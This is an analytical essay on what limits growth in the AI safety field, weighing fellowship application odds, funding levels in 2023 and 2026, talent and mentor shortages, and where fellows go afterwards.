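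A higher chance of getting in doesn't guarantee that applying is more worthwhile. Pivotal's other example is a professional with a 10% chance who values the non-financial benefits at £10,000 but would give up £16,000 of income. If the application takes three hours, valued at £60 an hour, applying for an ordinary place has an expected value of −£20.

The acceptance rate is a poor estimate of P because programmes don't choose at random. A reader of Pivotal's post suggested that a small group of applicants have a good chance while most have almost none. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 35 places, and 100 strong applicants get 30 of them. The strong applicants have a 30% chance and the other 900 have a 0.56% chance, both far from the overall acceptance rate of 3.5%. If the undergraduate in Pivotal's example were in the larger group, applying would almost exactly break even.

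The summer 2026 results at MATS are consistent with this. Streams ranked almost none of the stage 3 applicants with the lowest overall scores. People who had applied before did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them got through the early stages. They may have improved, or people who came close the first time may have been more likely to try again.

Pivotal suggests that applicants compare themselves with past fellows, but warns that they ranged from first-semester undergraduates to software engineers with decades of experience. Applying to more of its mentors probably raises the chance of getting in, though each mentor's application takes 15 to 90 minutes.

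The same reader argued that the model leaves out what else an applicant could do with the time. For someone applying as widely as they can, the alternative to a Pivotal application is another application, perhaps one with better odds and a greater chance of an interview to learn from. Pivotal replied that people can allow for this by putting a higher value on their time, which works if they actually do so. At £20 an hour, the undergraduate's four hours are worth £80, but if they could spend those hours on an application with an expected value of £300, Pivotal's £180 is the worse choice.

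## Whether talent, funding or mentorship limits growth

People explaining why AI safety doesn't grow faster usually blame a shortage of able people, money, or senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Each explanation is a claim about the bottleneck, the input whose increase would add the most positions or output given the present supply of the others. A high number of applicants per position is compatible with all three explanations.

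### A model with three inputs

Suppose every place in the field needs a qualified applicant, a share of a mentor's time, and money for a salary or stipend. Then:

places filled = the smallest of qualified applicants, mentor capacity and funded places

Mentor capacity is the number of junior people that available senior researchers can supervise well. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and each row assumes 2,000 applicants.

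| Qualified applicants | Mentor capacity | Funded places | Places filled | Applicants per place filled | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | 150 | 60 | 33 | Talent |
| 400 | 60 | 150 | 60 | 33 | Mentorship |
| 400 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 33 | Funding |

There are 33 applicants per place in every case, but a donor who pays for 50 more places adds 50 people if funding is the constraint and nobody otherwise. Even when funding is the constraint, mentors have room for only 60 more people, so paying for places beyond that adds nobody.

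The rows do differ in what is left unused. When talent is scarce, mentors have 60 free slots and there is money for 90 more places. When mentors are scarce, there is still money for 90 more places, but 340 qualified people have no place. When money is scarce, 340 qualified people again have no place, although mentors have room for 60 of them. Unspent money, free mentor slots and qualified people without places are therefore better evidence of what limits growth than the number of applicants is.

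The model is too simple in two ways. Money can buy mentors' time, for example by paying senior researchers to leave other work. The hiring bar also depends on how much supervision an employer can offer. Perhaps 400 of the 2,000 applicants could do good work with regular supervision, but only 60 could do it with almost none. An employer whose senior staff are busy will count only the 60 as qualified, so a shortage of mentors will look like a shortage of talent.

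### Funding in 2023 and 2026

Many people who want to work on AI safety can't find a job or a grant, but this doesn't show that money is short. That conclusion assumes organisations would take them on if they could afford to, and even a rich employer rejects people below its bar. Funders are a better source of evidence, because they know whether they are turning down projects they would like to support.

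In mid-2023, funding limited some alignment grantmakers. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, Wentworth (2023) reported that grantmakers had told him in conversation that they had had more money than promising projects for years, but that this had reversed within a month or two.

His account was second-hand, but the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects, published figures that support it. The fund's *April 2023* (2023) reports spending of about $1 million a month and reserves of just under $1 million at the start of July. The fund had raised its bar so far that it would have refused 28% of its grants from 2022. It had thought those projects worth paying for a year before, so a lack of money was limiting its grants.

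Linch and calebp (2023) appealed for donations at the end of August in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. Two weeks later, Linch reported that LTFF had about $3.3 million more, including matching money from Open Philanthropy, and was no longer very funding-constrained for the next six months or so.

Two people who replied to Wentworth gave different explanations of what limited Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. One had asked its staff at a conference, and they blamed a lack of qualified grantmakers. The other said that it had publicly raised its bar for funding after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors, and that funders do this when money is short. Both could be right, since a funder can have less money than it expected and still be slow to spend it.

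Far more funding was available by late 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. It says staff time is the main obstacle to doing more.

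Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, whose expected 2026 totals add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. Some money appears twice, because funders also give to each other, and two of the 13 have no 2025 figure. Still, such a large increase is evidence against a general shortage of money.

However, a foundation needs grantmakers to approve grants before its money can pay salaries. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that Coefficient Giving routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer new grantmakers than it planned. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and said that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year.

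A commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving, and that others could use more but not well enough to meet its funding standard. Others were waiting because no one had time to assess them. An employer can therefore lack the money to hire an applicant even when its main funder can't spend its own money fast enough.

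Another commenter tried to test the claim by dividing the roughly 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety by about 50 grantmakers. That gives 28 people per grantmaker, or roughly three organisations of ordinary size, which doesn't sound like an impossible workload. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that much of the work is finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet, but the commenter wasn't convinced. This ratio has the same weakness as applicants per place, since it leaves out how much work each grant takes.

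Funding for small grants did not move in line with total funding. LTFF gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to Manifund, and closed in August 2026. Newcomers who needed a few months' funding may have struggled to get it in 2025, even though Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments that year. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has since filled much of that gap. It has made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026.

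### Jobs that stay open

The argument for a talent shortage is that some organisations have the money for a job and receive hundreds of applications but still can't fill it, so suitable people must be rare. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is the broadest attempt to check this. In late April 2026 she gathered the posts and documents she could find from about the previous three years, and she also did five interviews with senior operations staff. Her findings vary widely by type of work.

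| Type of work | Who is scarce | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers, research managers, information-security experts | Published interviews, surveys and job listings |
| Policy and governance | People with both technical and policy knowledge, experienced political operators | Unpublished data; the fullest public source dates from 2023 |
| Operations and field-building | Senior managers, people who know the field well | Her interviews, unpublished data and anecdotes |
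| Grantmaking | Grantmakers generally; 30 to 60 work on AI safety worldwide | Grantmakers' own posts |
| Leadership and founding | Probably leaders; unclear for founders | Anecdotes |

Junior researchers, who make up most fellowship applicants, are missing from the middle column. Programmes can therefore have 20 or 30 applicants per place while employers fail to find a head of operations.

In spring 2026, Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation argued that the field lacks generalists, meaning people who manage programmes, run organisations or recruit staff. By their count, about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven fellowships for other kinds of work would train about 300.

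This imbalance does not by itself show a shortage. They also estimate that a few thousand people work as researchers and a few hundred in other roles, so the trainees are divided in roughly the same proportion as the existing jobs. To show a shortage, they would need to compare the number of trainees with the number of vacancies.

Their other evidence is more relevant. They report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five are qualified. These estimates are impressions from their own hiring and from conversations with about 30 organisation leaders. If the estimates are even roughly right, generalist posts resemble the first row of the model and junior research posts resemble one of the other rows.

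The result also depends on what employers require. To count as qualified, an applicant had to be committed to the mission, know a good deal about AI safety, and be generally competent. Few people outside the field know enough about AI safety to qualify, however good they are at running things. Kairos and Constellation accept that an outsider can do finance or legal work, but think a programme manager without a background in AI safety would miss valuable opportunities.

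Żurek takes a similar view of field-building, writing that almost no pool of experienced candidates exists outside the community. When a reader questioned this, she said that such people exist but are hard to find because they have no common job title or community to recruit from. Another reader disagreed, saying that environmental, labour and religious movements have decades of experience in this work and that many of their networks are on sites like LinkedIn. Neither side had evidence on how outsiders perform once hired, which would settle whether employers are asking for too much.

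Most of these sources also have a stake in the answer. Kairos and Constellation published their estimate in the announcement of a new training programme for 15 to 30 generalists, and Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving. MATS (2026) describes its purpose as solving the "talent pipeline bottleneck". 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, which urges more people to become grantmakers, discloses that Coefficient Giving is the charity's main funder. Żurek warns that she relied heavily on posts by MATS and Coefficient Giving staff. These people see more applications than anyone else, so their impressions are useful, but agreement among several of them is not independent confirmation.

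In grantmaking, an apparent talent shortage can turn out to be a shortage of managers. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving had hired four generalists during or soon after university, and that all of them moved large sums within 18 months. Young people can evidently do the job, but he added that his organisation can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers.

### Too few supervisors

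John Teichman of MATS heard the same complaint across much of the field in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work. They updated a set of 31 interviews from early 2024, which Kidd (2024) described in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*.

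The interviewees argue that new researchers need supervision, and that a senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality of the work suffers. In their view, organisations can raise money faster than they can find senior researchers, so they hire only people who can work almost independently from the start and turn away others who could have become good researchers with help.

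This would also explain why employers value a recommendation from a trusted colleague above publications or interviews. They have so little time for supervision that they need to avoid hiring mistakes, and someone who has worked with a candidate for months knows how much help that person needs. Fellowships let mentors find this out, although some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close direction.

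Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, and he doesn't say how many interviewees blamed a lack of supervisors. Employers may also find it easier to say they have no time to train people than to say the applicants weren't good enough. Some large organisations did have the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them. The three-input model leaves out this constraint, which neither more donor money nor more applicants would remove.

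MATS's acceptance rate for mentors had fallen to 27% by winter 2026. This is rough evidence against a simple shortage of mentors, because a training programme short of mentors should accept nearly every suitable volunteer. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reported that mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold. At those rates, the number of fellow applicants per mentor applicant falls by about 18% a year.

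Perhaps most of the mentors MATS rejected weren't good enough, in which case good mentors are still scarce and the acceptance rate only shows that more people now want the role. Or perhaps MATS had no places for their fellows, in which case it was limited by money, office space or programme staff. MATS could show which explanation is right by publishing how it rated the mentors it turned down and how many more fellows its chosen mentors would have taken. It places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors per cohort, so some mentors might have had room for another.

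The summer 2026 waiting list shows that MATS as a whole was not short of qualified applicants that summer. The limit could have been mentors or places, but the list doesn't show which.

The test is also better evidence about training than about jobs. A mentor takes on a fellow for about three months, and MATS pays the stipend, while an employer has to supervise a junior researcher for years. Many people who would gladly mentor a fellow may lack the capacity to supervise an employee. The interviewees could therefore be right about hiring even if MATS has more good mentors than it can use.

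One partial remedy is for research managers to take over some of the supervision. Żurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, but she also lists research managers among the hardest people to find.

### Where fellows go next

If jobs were much scarcer than training places, people who finish a fellowship should often leave the field or start another. Christopher Clay looked for this in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, using 647 profiles from nine fellowships that can lead directly to a job. Of these fellows, 11.1% had done another fellowship afterwards, and about 80% were still working in AI safety.

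The repeat rate was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, which led Clay to suggest that ERA works partly as a feeder for other fellowships. He thought the overall rate showed some inefficiency. A commenter disagreed, arguing that some people may need six months of support to change careers instead of three.

These figures suggest that, for the people admitted, getting into the fellowship was harder than getting a job afterwards. They don't show that rejected applicants would also have found work with training, because programmes try to pick the people employers will want.

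The 80% is also a rough estimate. Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. His sample includes only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to mention it. It also includes some current fellows, who have had no chance to leave the field or start another programme. MATS reports a similar figure, 80%, for its alumni from before 2025, but Żurek doubts that fellowships in general do as well, particularly short or remote ones.

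Larger cohorts will make the past rate harder to maintain, whatever it was. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026 stayed in the field, it would have to absorb 1,600 to 2,000 more people. Kidd estimated that the number of working researchers was growing by 25% a year, which would add 750 to a base of 3,000. The comparison overstates the problem, because some people attend two programmes in a year and others are students who aren't looking for a job yet. Funding has also grown a great deal since Kidd wrote. But if training continues to expand faster than employment, jobs will limit growth more than training places do, and the first sign would probably be more people going from one fellowship to the next.

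### Less junior work

The people MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years, because of AI, organisations would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people who can choose research directions and judge what AI systems produce. They had already noticed that senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools than junior engineers do. Senior engineers recognise badly designed code and have the tool correct it, while junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later.

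At the time of the interviews, technical teams still mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established research agenda. Research fellowships mainly train such people, so the programmes may be expanding to meet a demand that is about to shrink. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked, but his impression was that the predictions were right about the direction.

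If the interviewees are right, a senior researcher with good AI tools might need fewer assistants and would have less reason to train them. Finding more mentors would then add fewer junior places than the simple model implies, because that model assumes organisations want to fill every place they can supervise and pay for. Employers would still need experienced researchers, most of whom start out as juniors and are trained on the job.
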